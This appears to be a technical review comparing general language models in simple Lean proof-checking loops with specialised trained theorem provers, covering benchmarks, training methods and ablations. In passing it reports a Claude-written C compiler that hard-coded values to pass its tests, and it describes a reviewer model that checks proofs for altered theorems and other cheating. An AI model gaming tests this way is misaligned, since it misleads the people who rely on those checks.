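# General language models with tools versus purpose-built reasoning systems

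## The claim and the systems it compares

Engineers who want a computer to solve hard problems in mathematics or programming have two broad options. They can train a model for that one kind of work, such as writing proofs that a computer can check, or they can connect a general language model, of the sort that also drafts letters and answers questions, to a few tools. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, wrote that their results "point to an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops", and they tied the shift to language models becoming more capable. They work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaProof, one of the best-known specialised systems, so the shift they describe is away from an approach their own laboratory has used.

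They claim that general models, running in a simple loop of trying, checking and retrying, are taking over work that until recently needed systems trained for it. This claim is much broader than their experiment, in which a basic agent proved the same nine open problems as a far more elaborate agent but cost more to run on the harder problems. How far the claim holds depends on what counts as a specialised system and what it would take to replace one.

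### Models, tools and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, a review of the field, contrast language models with older machine learning models, which each learned one fixed mapping, such as from a picture to a label. A language model learns from many tasks at once, and the user's text selects the task. Mathematics suits such a model because a proof or calculation largely consists of producing the next sensible step.

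Text prediction alone teaches a model what proofs look like, but not necessarily how to produce correct ones. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. The score can come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, from human preferences, or from a second model. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, describes how this kind of training improved the long reasoning that its o1 model writes before answering, making the model better at correcting its own errors, splitting a problem into parts and dropping an approach that was failing.

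On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. To do more, it needs tool calls. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, to run a program or search a library. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The harness also calls the model, controls which parts of its earlier work the model receives, and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary, gives the common formula "Agent = Model + Harness" but notes that usage is unsettled, with some people preferring "scaffold" for all or part of the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together. A high score may be due as much to the harness as to the model.

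Harnesses vary widely in complexity. In a simple agentic loop, the model writes an answer, a checker tests it, and the model sees any error message and tries again. The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus, the DeepMind framework behind the May 2026 claim, is close to this. It runs subagents, copies of the same model that work on the same problem without sharing anything. A more elaborate version in the same framework keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, has other models rank them, and uses the rankings to choose which to develop next.

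All of this uses test-time compute, the computing done when a model is in use rather than in training. A system can use it for longer reasoning, more separate attempts or more rounds of the loop. OpenAI found that o1 improved with both more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. This complicates almost every comparison between systems, because a weak system with a thousand attempts may outscore a strong one with a single attempt. Evaluators try to account for this with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prover named Hilbert solved roughly 46% of PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate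 competition, with one attempt per problem and 70% with 1,840.

### Lean

Much of the mathematical evidence involves Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean was introduced in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). It is not an AI system, but AI systems can write it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, reports that more than 200,000 people have installed its programming environment. The following example, lightly adapted from slides by de Moura, proves that the square of an odd number is odd. The text after each double dash is a comment for human readers.

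```lean
-- A number is odd if it is one more than twice some k.
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

-- If m is odd, then m * m is odd.
theorem odd_square : odd m → odd (m * m) := by
  intro ⟨j, h⟩               -- write m as 2 * j + 1
  simp [h, odd]              -- substitute that into the goal
  exists 2 * j * j + 2 * j   -- name the k that works
  lia                        -- let Lean finish the arithmetic
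```

The four lines after `by` are tactics, or proof steps. Lean runs them in order and keeps a list of what remains to be proved. The proof is finished when the list is empty. If the third tactic contained the wrong number, the last one would fail, and Lean would report an error and the equation it could not prove. A person or a language model can learn from that message where the argument broke. A simple agentic loop does little more than pass the message to the model.

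Tactics can be long, complicated and faulty without endangering the result, because they only assemble a complete proof in Lean's underlying logic. A small separate program, the kernel, checks whether that proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote it. De Moura describes a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for someone to audit completely, with independent versions in other programming languages as a cross-check.

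Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. A mathematician or a model can use it to write a proof sketch, which states a few intermediate results, marks each one `sorry`, and shows that the theorem follows from them. They can then fill in the missing proofs later. According to Lean's reference manual, `sorry` relies on an axiom that can prove anything, so a finished proof should not use it. A command that lists a theorem's axioms shows whether its proof depends on `sorry`.

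Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. According to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), the library held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors by August 2026. Someone proving a theorem in a field that Mathlib covers well can cite existing results, but in a thinly covered field they also have to supply the missing definitions and background theorems.

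Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The kernel guarantees only the first, and this limit affects everything built on it. If the definition of `odd` in the example had left out the "+ 1", the theorem would be a true statement about even numbers under a misleading name, and the kernel would still accept a correct proof of it. Such errors are called misformalisations, and a human reader is needed to catch them.

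### What "specialised" can mean

"Purpose-built" most often refers to a model's weights. Developers train a general model further on material from one field, such as mathematical text from the web and worked solutions, and then use reinforcement learning on problems in that field. Requena and colleagues recall that a few years ago general models wrote Lean poorly and often needed training specific to the language, though recent models have closed much of that gap. Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained to repair proofs using the compiler's messages, is a purpose-built system of this kind.

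A system can also be specialised in how it uses its model. People can write rules for sampling, filtering and choosing answers in one domain, which OpenAI's report calls "domain-specific, hand-engineered inference strategies". OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and gave it both specially trained weights and rules of this kind. The later o3 used no such rules.

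Other systems put a general model inside an elaborate harness without adapting its weights to the task. Ju and Dong cite Aletheia, a Google agent for research mathematics that coordinates separate components for generating, verifying and revising an argument. Such a harness may contain few rules about any particular branch of mathematics, but it is more complex than a simple loop.

Weights and harness can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

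| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| **General weights** | AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | AlphaProof Nexus, agent with a shared pool of ranked proofs |
| **Specialised weights** | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Seed-Prover 1.5 |

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 combines a model trained for Lean with library search, a method for splitting theorems into lemmas, and a separate geometry engine. OpenAI's o1-ioi belongs in the same cell because it uses hand-built rules.

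The DeepMind sentence describes a move from the bottom row to the top left cell. For a system like Seed-Prover 1.5, that means changing both the weights and the harness, and much of the available evidence concerns only one of them. If a general model does well inside a large harness, that shows the task doesn't require special weights, but not whether it requires the harness.

Several important systems fit more than one row. The most powerful AlphaProof Nexus agent is run by a general model that can pass difficult steps to AlphaProof, and Hilbert likewise combines informal reasoning with a specialised Lean prover. The word "general" is also hard to pin down. Ju and Dong reserve "problem-specific" for systems such as AlphaGeometry, which handles only Euclidean geometry, and classify even mathematics-only language models as general-purpose. Developers usually train general models on a great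 deal of mathematics and code, and de Moura's slides describe Mathlib as the dataset that every AI mathematics system trains on. A model is general if its training served many uses and the person using it has not adapted it further. Some of the specialised training that seems to have disappeared may therefore have become part of the training of general models.

### What "replacing" can mean

By the most familiar test, a general system replaces a specialised one if it solves more of the same problems. For the comparison to be fair, an evaluator has to give both systems comparable budgets and use problems that neither model was trained on. Even a fair comparison doesn't show why one system did better. Requena and colleagues point out that because the underlying models keep improving, it is hard to tell whether a new prover's gains come from its design or from a newer model. Separating the two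 takes an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part while holding the rest fixed.

A general system might instead reach the same result for less money. Requena and colleagues make a claim of this type for their own minimal agent, reporting performance competitive with leading provers at "a fraction of their cost". Testing such a claim requires the cost of each solved problem, including failed attempts and, for a specialised system, some account of the training cost. The cheaper system may not have the higher score, but someone with hundreds of routine lemmas to prove could sensibly choose it even if it failed on the hardest few.

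Replacement can also mean that people habitually choose general models over specialised systems. De Moura reports that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's general model Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. Claude, which had no special training for theorem proving, then proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. De Moura adds in his slides that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reorganised more than 10,000 lines across Mathlib. These cases are informative because the people involved know the field's tools as well as anyone, but they are anecdotes. A claim about general practice needs usage figures or a record of which systems produced published results. It would also have to account for the teams still training specialised models. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance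 in Coding Competitions* (2026), for example, describes a competition-specific system that its developers ran live during the 2026 informatics olympiad.

People can change which systems they use even if the scores stay the same. Requena and colleagues observe that complex provers are hard to set up and may quickly lose their practical value as new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear. An "ongoing shift" is a trend, which a single comparison can't show, so each of these tests needs repeating over time.

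### Why mathematics and programming

In both fields, unlike most other intellectual work, a machine can check the answer. OpenAI's report calls programming problems "objectively gradable". The judges run a submitted program on a set of test inputs, within limits on time and memory, and count what it gets right. Proofs in ordinary language have no comparable check, and expert readers make mistakes. Ju and Dong recall a 1994 paper on the Busemann–Petty problem, a question about the volumes of convex bodies, in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the discipline. Its conclusion was wrong, and a 1999 paper established the opposite answer in dimension four. Lean's proof checker would probably have caught such an error.

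The checker is also why the two designs compete here. Builders of specialised systems use it during training, so that faulty arguments get no reward, however plausible they sound. Users of a general model can use the same checker to get error messages when they run the model, without training anything. If those messages are good enough, special training adds less.

Formal mathematics offers stronger checks than programming, because a proof covers every case while tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. De Moura says that testing provides confidence and proof provides a guarantee, and gives the example of a C compiler written by Claude that hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. A system writing Lean can also consult the actual judge after every edit, whereas a programming olympiad contestant sees some public test cases and has a limited number of submissions (50 per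 problem in 2024). A retry loop should therefore get more useful feedback in formal mathematics than in contest programming.

Some mathematical results were achieved without this arrangement. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which people have to grade. Such results are evidence of how well general models reason, but not much evidence of what a loop around a proof checker adds.

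## How specialised theorem provers are trained and search

### Why developers trained provers

People have written far less Lean than ordinary mathematical prose, so early language models had few examples of it to learn from. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this shortage had held back machine learning in formal languages. Models that worked in ordinary language had far more material, though they could produce plausible but wrong intermediate steps.

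General models lagged well behind trained provers in this period. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists results on miniF2F, a set of formal statements drawn largely from school competitions. In February 2024, COPRA, a system that let the general model GPT-4 Turbo search the library and make up to 100 calls per problem, proved 30.7% of the test statements. HyperTree Proof Search, a trained system with only 600 million weights, had reached 41.0% in 2022, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, with 7 billion, reached 63.5% in August 2024. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used about 200,000 generations per problem to reach that score, so the gap reflects search effort as well as training.

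Many existing Lean statements were faulty. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people checked a sample from one collection and found that more than 80% of the problems still unsolved were misformalised.

Reinforcement learning gets round part of the shortage, because it needs statements to practise on but no finished proofs.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by combining a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, its earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant, as a single-player game. The position is the list of goals left to prove, each move is a tactic (a command that carries out a proof step), and the player wins when no goals remain.

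The model is small, with 3 billion weights according to the supplementary tables of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained it on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the next tactic in the library's own proof.

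The next stage was to produce problems. A version of Google's general model Gemini, fine-tuned for translation, turned about one million informal problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025), in a press release on the paper, reports 80 million resulting statements, which implies dozens of formal versions of each problem. Many were presumably mistranslated, but that does less harm in training than in a contest, because a mistranslated statement is still a precise one that the model can try to prove or refute. Hubert and colleagues set half of the attempts to look for a disproof.

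The main reinforcement learning run then lasted a million training steps, with 4,096 examples in each batch. Mathlib still supplied a tenth of the material, and the rest came from AlphaProof's own searches. A scheduling program chose which statements to attempt, giving almost no weight to those AlphaProof had fully proved and none to those it had disproved. A new statement received 250 search simulations, and each failure raised the allowance by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement reaches that limit only after about 27 failed attempts, so the system uses little computation on problems that are easy or, at first, hopeless.

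Two estimates from the model guide each search. The policy proposes tactics for the current state, six at a time in AlphaProof. The value estimates how promising a state is. Programs in the AlphaZero family combine the two by trying the tactic with the highest score under a rule of roughly this form:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

At each state, the search tries the tactic with the highest score, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value the search has found after playing the tactic, P is the policy's preference for it, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the tactic there, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a state nine times, trying tactic A eight times and tactic B once. If A has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, it scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.70. If B has Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3, it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85, so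 the search tries B next, although A has the higher Q and P. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on Q.

Unlike a move in a board game, a tactic in a proof can split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, produces a base case and an inductive step. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, AlphaProof passes the value of the hardest subgoal back up the tree. Averaging the values would overrate a goal with an easy base case and a hopeless inductive step.

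For the hardest problems, the developers added a final stage called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates variants of the problem (millions, according to Hubert and colleagues) and repeats the training loop on them until it can prove the original. Some problems at the 2024 olympiad took up to three days. The supplementary tables give the following solve rates on past olympiad problems, with computing measured in running time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

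| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Search and training on variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Search and training on variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The result in the third row took 100 times as much compute as the one in the second, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training. Combinatorics problems remained hard at every compute budget.

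AlphaProof also relied on people and on a general model. Experts translated the 2024 contest problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, the developers had the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model generate hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage of the paper that a reader quotes in a thread started by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*.

### Whole-proof models

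AlphaProof runs Lean after every tactic, whereas a whole-proof model reasons at length in ordinary language and writes a complete Lean file before checking it. Goedel-Prover-V2 is a whole-proof model that also uses Lean's error messages to repair its proof. In tests by Lin and colleagues, two rounds of repair raised the larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, with 32 attempts per problem.

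The team started from Qwen3, a family of general models, and trained versions with 8 and 32 billion weights. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, supplied the first proofs to imitate. The team then used expert iteration, which means repeatedly running the model on a large set of statements and training it on the proofs that Lean accepts. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half the inputs were for writing complete proofs and half were for repairing failed ones. In both cases, the model was rewarded only if the finished proof passed. The team used only problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than three quarters of its attempts, because when all attempts succeed or all fail, the model can't learn which ones were better.

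To find enough problems of suitable difficulty, the team reused failed proofs. These often contain sensible intermediate goals, which a Lean tactic can extract as separate statements. Some of these statements are false, so the team added the negation of each one to the training set. A general model also wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

Seed-Prover 1.5 falls between these two approaches. Its prover submits one lemma at a time and stores each one that compiles so it doesn't have to write it again. It can also search Mathlib and run Python, with up to 28 tool calls per attempt. ByteDance trained the prover with a reward of +1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else (*Seed-Prover 1.5*, 2025). Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average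 number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 as the model learned to make fewer unnecessary ones.

A second model, trained separately, converts a proof in ordinary language into a proof sketch. Lean can't confirm that the sketch's lemmas are true, or easier to prove than the theorem, so this model was trained with a different reward. The reward was +1 only if the sketch had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check and scored at least 0.7 for quality from a language model acting as judge. It was −1 if the natural-language prover judged any lemma false. This reward is less dependable than a proof check because it relies partly on models' judgements, but a poor sketch can only waste effort, since Lean still checks the final proof.

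When the system runs, a third model writes the initial proof in ordinary language. The sketch model divides it into lemmas, and the Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each one. If it can do neither, the system breaks that lemma into smaller ones. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the plan.

### Aristotle

Harmonic's Aristotle, described in *Aristotle* (2025), combines a search like AlphaProof's with a lemma-writing process like Seed-Prover's, and uses a separate program for plane geometry. One large language model provides both the policy and the value, and it can reason in ordinary language before choosing a tactic. Harmonic trained the policy on nontrivial proofs that the search had found. It trained the value on states from those proofs and on nearby states that the search had refuted or had failed to prove despite considerable effort.

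The search picks the most promising tactic. If that tactic creates several subgoals, the search works on the one that looks hardest first, to avoid spending time on the others if that one can't be proved. The system also tries to prove the negation of each goal so that it can abandon false ones, and it merges states that differ only superficially so that two routes to the same position share their results.

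Around this search, the model drafts an informal proof, divides it into short lemmas, translates their statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. If the theorem remains unproved, it keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones. Harmonic can also retrain the model on the searches Aristotle has already run on a hard problem and its lemmas, whereas AlphaProof learns at this stage from variants of the problem.

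The geometry program, Yuclid, works outside Lean. It applies a fixed set of geometric rules, along with algebra on lengths and angles, until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing more. On a standard set of 30 olympiad geometry problems, it solved 17 by deduction alone and ran out of deductions on the other 13. The whole set took about 0.4 seconds in total on one processor core, excluding diagram preparation. The unsolved problems typically need an extra point or line that the question doesn't mention, and Ju and Dong explain that deduction can't introduce new objects. In AlphaGeometry, on which Harmonic based its solver, a language model proposes these additions.

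Aristotle's Lean search can prove some geometry without this engine. *Euclean* (2026), a project that automatically translates geometry problems into Lean, reports running Aristotle on 100 of its translations. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were false, trivially misformalised or open to a concrete counterexample. Because more than half of the statements were unusable, the results reflect the quality of the translations as much as the prover's ability.

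### Versions, competition problems and hardware

A trained prover learns Lean and Mathlib as they were on a particular date. Lin and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on Lean 4.9, and ByteDance fixed Seed-Prover 1.5's library search to version 4.22.0 of Mathlib. Lean's developers and Mathlib's contributors continue to rename theorems and change how tactics behave. In the thread started by Wieser, a reader copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean and got an error. Another participant attributed the error to a substantial change in `field_simp`, a tactic for simplifying fractions. The proof still establishes the theorem and should run in the version AlphaProof's team used, but anyone who wants to use it in a current project has to repair it.

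ByteDance found that Seed-Prover 1.5 searched the library less often in later stages of training while its results improved, apparently because it had memorised useful theorems. Remembering a theorem saves time only while its name in the library stays the same. General models can also remember outdated names, so the advantage lies mainly with systems that look up theorems in the current library, whether or not developers trained them for Lean.

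Competition problems are convenient for training because they are plentiful and clearly stated, but much of mathematics is different. A Nature Asia press release on the AlphaProof paper notes that the developers acknowledge limits on other kinds of difficult problem. ByteDance broadened its training material with formalised graduate textbooks, and Harmonic trained Aristotle on many kinds of formal mathematics before adapting it to the olympiad. During training, Aristotle made new contributions to Mathlib and caught mistakes in a popular textbook.

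These systems are also hard for outsiders to run. At its largest compute budget, AlphaProof used 500 TPU-days on a single problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 needs three cooperating models and Lean servers. Even the comparatively modest Goedel-Prover-V2 used 144 high-end Nvidia chips to generate repair examples from a larger model. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that Harmonic offers Aristotle through a public API, so outsiders can use it without running it themselves. General models also need large data centres, but their vendors already operate these for other customers.

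### Unfamiliar mathematics

The most direct test of transfer comes from combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in sequences of symbols, which Mathlib doesn't cover. In *LAMP*, Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) wrote the missing definitions and 90 theorems to prove, then gave every system the same background material. Three trained provers, including Goedel-Prover-V2, proved between 1.1% and 8.9% of the theorems. Kimi K2.6, a general model, proved 58.9% without an agent harness and 96.7% with the one built for the paper. Srinivasan and Patawar conclude that the trained provers could not use definitions supplied at test time, whereas a general model could read and apply them.

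The size of this gap is doubtful. The trained models were small, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and each system had a single attempt. As a check, Srinivasan and Patawar ran Goedel-Prover-V2 on ten miniF2F problems. The 32-billion-weight version solved two, and the smaller version solved six. The model's developers reported 88.1%, though with 32 attempts per problem, so something in the set-up probably lowered its scores.

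Other results also suggest weak transfer, though less dramatically. In ByteDance's comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 of 660 undergraduate competition problems, but only 2 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems in FATE-H and none of 100 in the harder FATE-X. Seed-Prover 1.5's full system solved 80 in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X, so specialised training doesn't confine a model to contests. Seed-Prover 1.5 made about ten library searches per attempt on FATE-H, compared with one or two on the competition set. Harmonic also reports that retraining Aristotle during a task helps it with new definitions that have few supporting theorems. The evidence of weak transfer is therefore strongest for small models with a fixed training set and no tools, though nobody ran Seed-Prover 1.5 or Aristotle on the theorems about words.

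### Specialised training in late 2026

Developers continued to train provers in 2026, and some turned from mathematics to code verification, proving that a program meets its specification. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. Goedel-Code-Prover learns to break a claim about a program into lemmas that Lean can check. Leanstral, from the French company Mistral, works on programs translated into Lean, and when it can't prove a property, it tries to disprove it.

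Researchers were also refining the training signal. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that uses Lean to mark each valid tactic in a failed proof and the first one that fails, so a model can learn from the valid steps instead of only treating the whole attempt as a failure. They also cite OProver, whose developers train it in repeated rounds on records of proofs being repaired.

Existing tests of code verification leave these efforts little room to show a gain. Ganguly and colleagues used Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, without further training and resolved 597 of 600 tasks in one industrial collection and all 189 in another, counting proofs that a stated property was false. *Eureka* (2026) reports 850 proofs in 866 verification tasks from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with downloadable weights and no task-specific training. In mathematics, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues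 found in *h1* (2026) that a closely related DeepSeek model in a simple loop solved more FATE-X problems than Leanstral 1.5 did in its published result.

Ganguly and colleagues, however, built a complex system in which agents can create further agents, and the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. Its results are therefore evidence about whether a prover needs specially trained weights, but not about whether a simple loop is enough.

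Training may still help with harder verification problems. Ganguly and colleagues generated new ones by writing solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, translating them into Lean and stating properties for their system to prove. It proved 1,054 of 2,000 properties within 30 minutes each. Some of the others may be false, since the process also produces properties that are meant to fail. They propose using these tasks to train provers by reinforcement learning but haven't yet tested this.

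ByteDance's results show that specialised training improves a model. But as of late 2026, trained provers had no clear lead over the newest general models in published code verification scores.

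## How a general model proves theorems in a loop, and what each part adds

How well a general model proves theorems in a simple agentic loop depends on what the harness shows it between attempts. Requena and colleagues built a minimal agent, AxProverBase, to find out which parts of a harness matter. They started with a bare model, added one part at a time and measured the effect of each.

### The loop

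AxProverBase starts from a Lean file in which one theorem lacks a proof, and then runs roughly these steps:

```
 1.  notes = empty; last_attempt = none
 2.  repeat until the iteration limit:
 3.      results  = one round of library and web searches by the model
 4.      proof    = the model's answer, given the theorem, last_attempt,
                    notes and results
 5.      feedback = Lean's response to the proof
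 6.      if Lean reports no errors and no sorry remains:
 7.          feedback = the reviewer's verdict
 8.          if the reviewer approves: return proof
 9.      notes = the model's revision of notes, given proof and feedback
10.      last_attempt = proof and feedback
11.  return "not proved"
```

Language models carry out lines 3, 4, 7 and 9, and ordinary software does the rest. If a proof contains `sorry`, the harness reports the goal at that point, so the model can leave gaps on purpose to get the exact goals it still has to prove. The reviewer in line 7 is another language model, which checks the proof for changes to the theorem and other forms of cheating.

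In the summer-school lecture *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, Stoskopf (2026) stresses that the model keeps nothing between calls and receives only what the harness sends. Lines 9 and 10 are therefore the only link between one attempt and the next. Without them, each pass through the loop would send the model the same prompt.

### A worked example

One theorem from Stoskopf's lecture is short enough to follow through the loop: if a and b are real numbers with a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. The proof takes one line on paper. A square is never negative, so 0 ≤ (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² = 2 − 2ab, and therefore ab ≤ 1.

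The model might first try `linarith`, a tactic that looks for a proof by adding up multiples of the known equations and inequalities.

```lean
theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ)
    (sum_sq : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  linarith
```

Lean rejects this with a message along these lines:

```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
a b : ℝ
sum_sq : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 2
a✝ : a * b > 1
⊢ False
```

The tactic assumed ab > 1, the opposite of the goal, and tried to derive a contradiction, which Lean writes as `False`. The lines above the ⊢ sign list every fact it could use. None of them connects ab to a² and b², and `linarith` treats these as three unrelated quantities, so it can't reach a contradiction by adding the listed inequalities. The model can record this in its notes and look for an inequality that involves all three. Applying Mathlib's theorem `sq_nonneg`, that squares are never negative,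 to a − b gives such an inequality.

```lean
theorem product_le_one (a b : ℝ)
    (sum_sq : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have link := sq_nonneg (a - b)   -- 0 ≤ (a - b)^2
  nlinarith
```

The tactic `nlinarith` extends `linarith` to problems with products. Lean accepts the proof, the reviewer confirms that the statement is unchanged, and the loop ends.

Requena and colleagues publish the full record of a real case that went much the same way. The theorem states that if ab = −ba in a ring (a system with addition and multiplication), then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². The model first relied on `ring`, a tactic that assumes the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and Lean's output showed that the tactic had made no progress. The notes recorded why it failed, and in the second attempt the model expanded each square by hand and the proof passed.

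The model was instructed to record facts in its notes and not to suggest strategies, but it still wrote a "Correct approach" entry naming the lemmas that the second proof used to expand the squares. The library searches mostly returned theorems about power series, polynomials and bit vectors, which were no use here.

### Why repair beats repeated sampling

A simpler way to spend more computing on a theorem is to ask for many separate proofs and keep any that Lean accepts. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, then

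pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p), 20 attempts succeed at least once 88% of the time. If p is 0.1%, they do so only 2% of the time, and it takes about 700 attempts to reach an even chance. When p is tiny, the chance of success in k attempts is roughly k × p, so doubling the number of attempts at best doubles a very small chance. The value of p varies widely across the problems in a benchmark, and repeated sampling mainly adds problems that the model could already solve occasionally. Requena and colleagues found that it hardly ever proved their most difficult theorems.

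*LEAP* (2026) gives a starker example from the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. With 128 independent attempts per problem and no feedback, the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of them. Neither did Goedel-Prover-V2, even though it was trained for Lean.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt uses the results of earlier ones. With feedback, neither assumption holds. Stoskopf gives the example of a 50-step task in which a model gets each step right 95% of the time. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. A second attempt from scratch raises that to 15%. If the checker instead identifies the failed steps and the model retries only those once, each step ends up right 99.75% of the time and the whole task 88% of the time.

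Real proofs are less tidy, since a repair can break something else, and a proof with the wrong strategy may have no steps worth keeping. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on one Putnam problem, B4, at the stage of drafting a proof in ordinary language. Revising a draft in response to criticism led to a complete Lean proof within 5 rounds, while 10 independent drafts did not. This is only one problem, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

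Repeating whole runs can still help once a loop is in place, because a run can get stuck. Moalla and colleagues, who built a simple loop called h1, tested this on five open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A single long run reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, counting failures, while groups of three shorter runs cost $202 to do as well. With larger budgets, however, repeated runs reached higher success rates than a single run.

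### What each part added

For their ablations, Requena and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 problems drawn at random from PutnamBench. They began with single shots, in which the model writes one complete proof and never sees Lean's response. Next they let the model see its previous attempt and the resulting errors. This improved results more than any other part, though the gains tapered off with more iterations, partly because the model kept repeating old mistakes.

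Memory brought the second-largest improvement. Of the two kinds tested, one showed the model its last five attempts in full, and the other had the model keep a short set of notes and rewrite them after each failure, as in line 9 of the loop. With the notes, the model proved on average 7% more theorems than with the full attempts, at a 20% lower total cost and with half as much variation between runs. A five-attempt history is long to read and leaves out anything earlier, while a note can last for the whole run.

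Search tools helped least, but the researchers added them when the model was already making fewer of the mistakes that a search might prevent. They might have helped more if added earlier.

The error counts show that the full system improved because the model spent fewer iterations struggling with Lean and a larger share of them on the mathematics. Compared with the version that had feedback alone, the full system made 53% fewer references to names that don't exist and 26% fewer syntax errors. The number of attempts that failed because a goal remained unproved hardly changed.

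The low ranking of search also reflects how AxProverBase uses it. The model gets one round of searches and must then write a whole proof, so it can't look up a theorem, try it and search again. In h1, the model edits a saved file in small steps, Lean compiles it after every edit, and the model can search Mathlib or test a fragment at any point. On the same 100 problems, h1 solved 69 with all its tools and 49 without the ones for searching, testing fragments and inspecting goals. Restoring any one search tool, or the ability to test fragments, recovered most of the loss. Performance seems to depend mainly on having some way to look things up or check them, and enough turns to use the results.

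Moalla and colleagues also found that notes helped a different model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 554 of the 672 PutnamBench problems without summaries between iterations and 598 with them.

### Changing the model

Requena and colleagues then kept the full loop fixed and changed the model. As single-shot provers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro each solved around 5% of the problems with 20 attempts. Inside the loop, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Within each family, the stronger model gained more from the loop.

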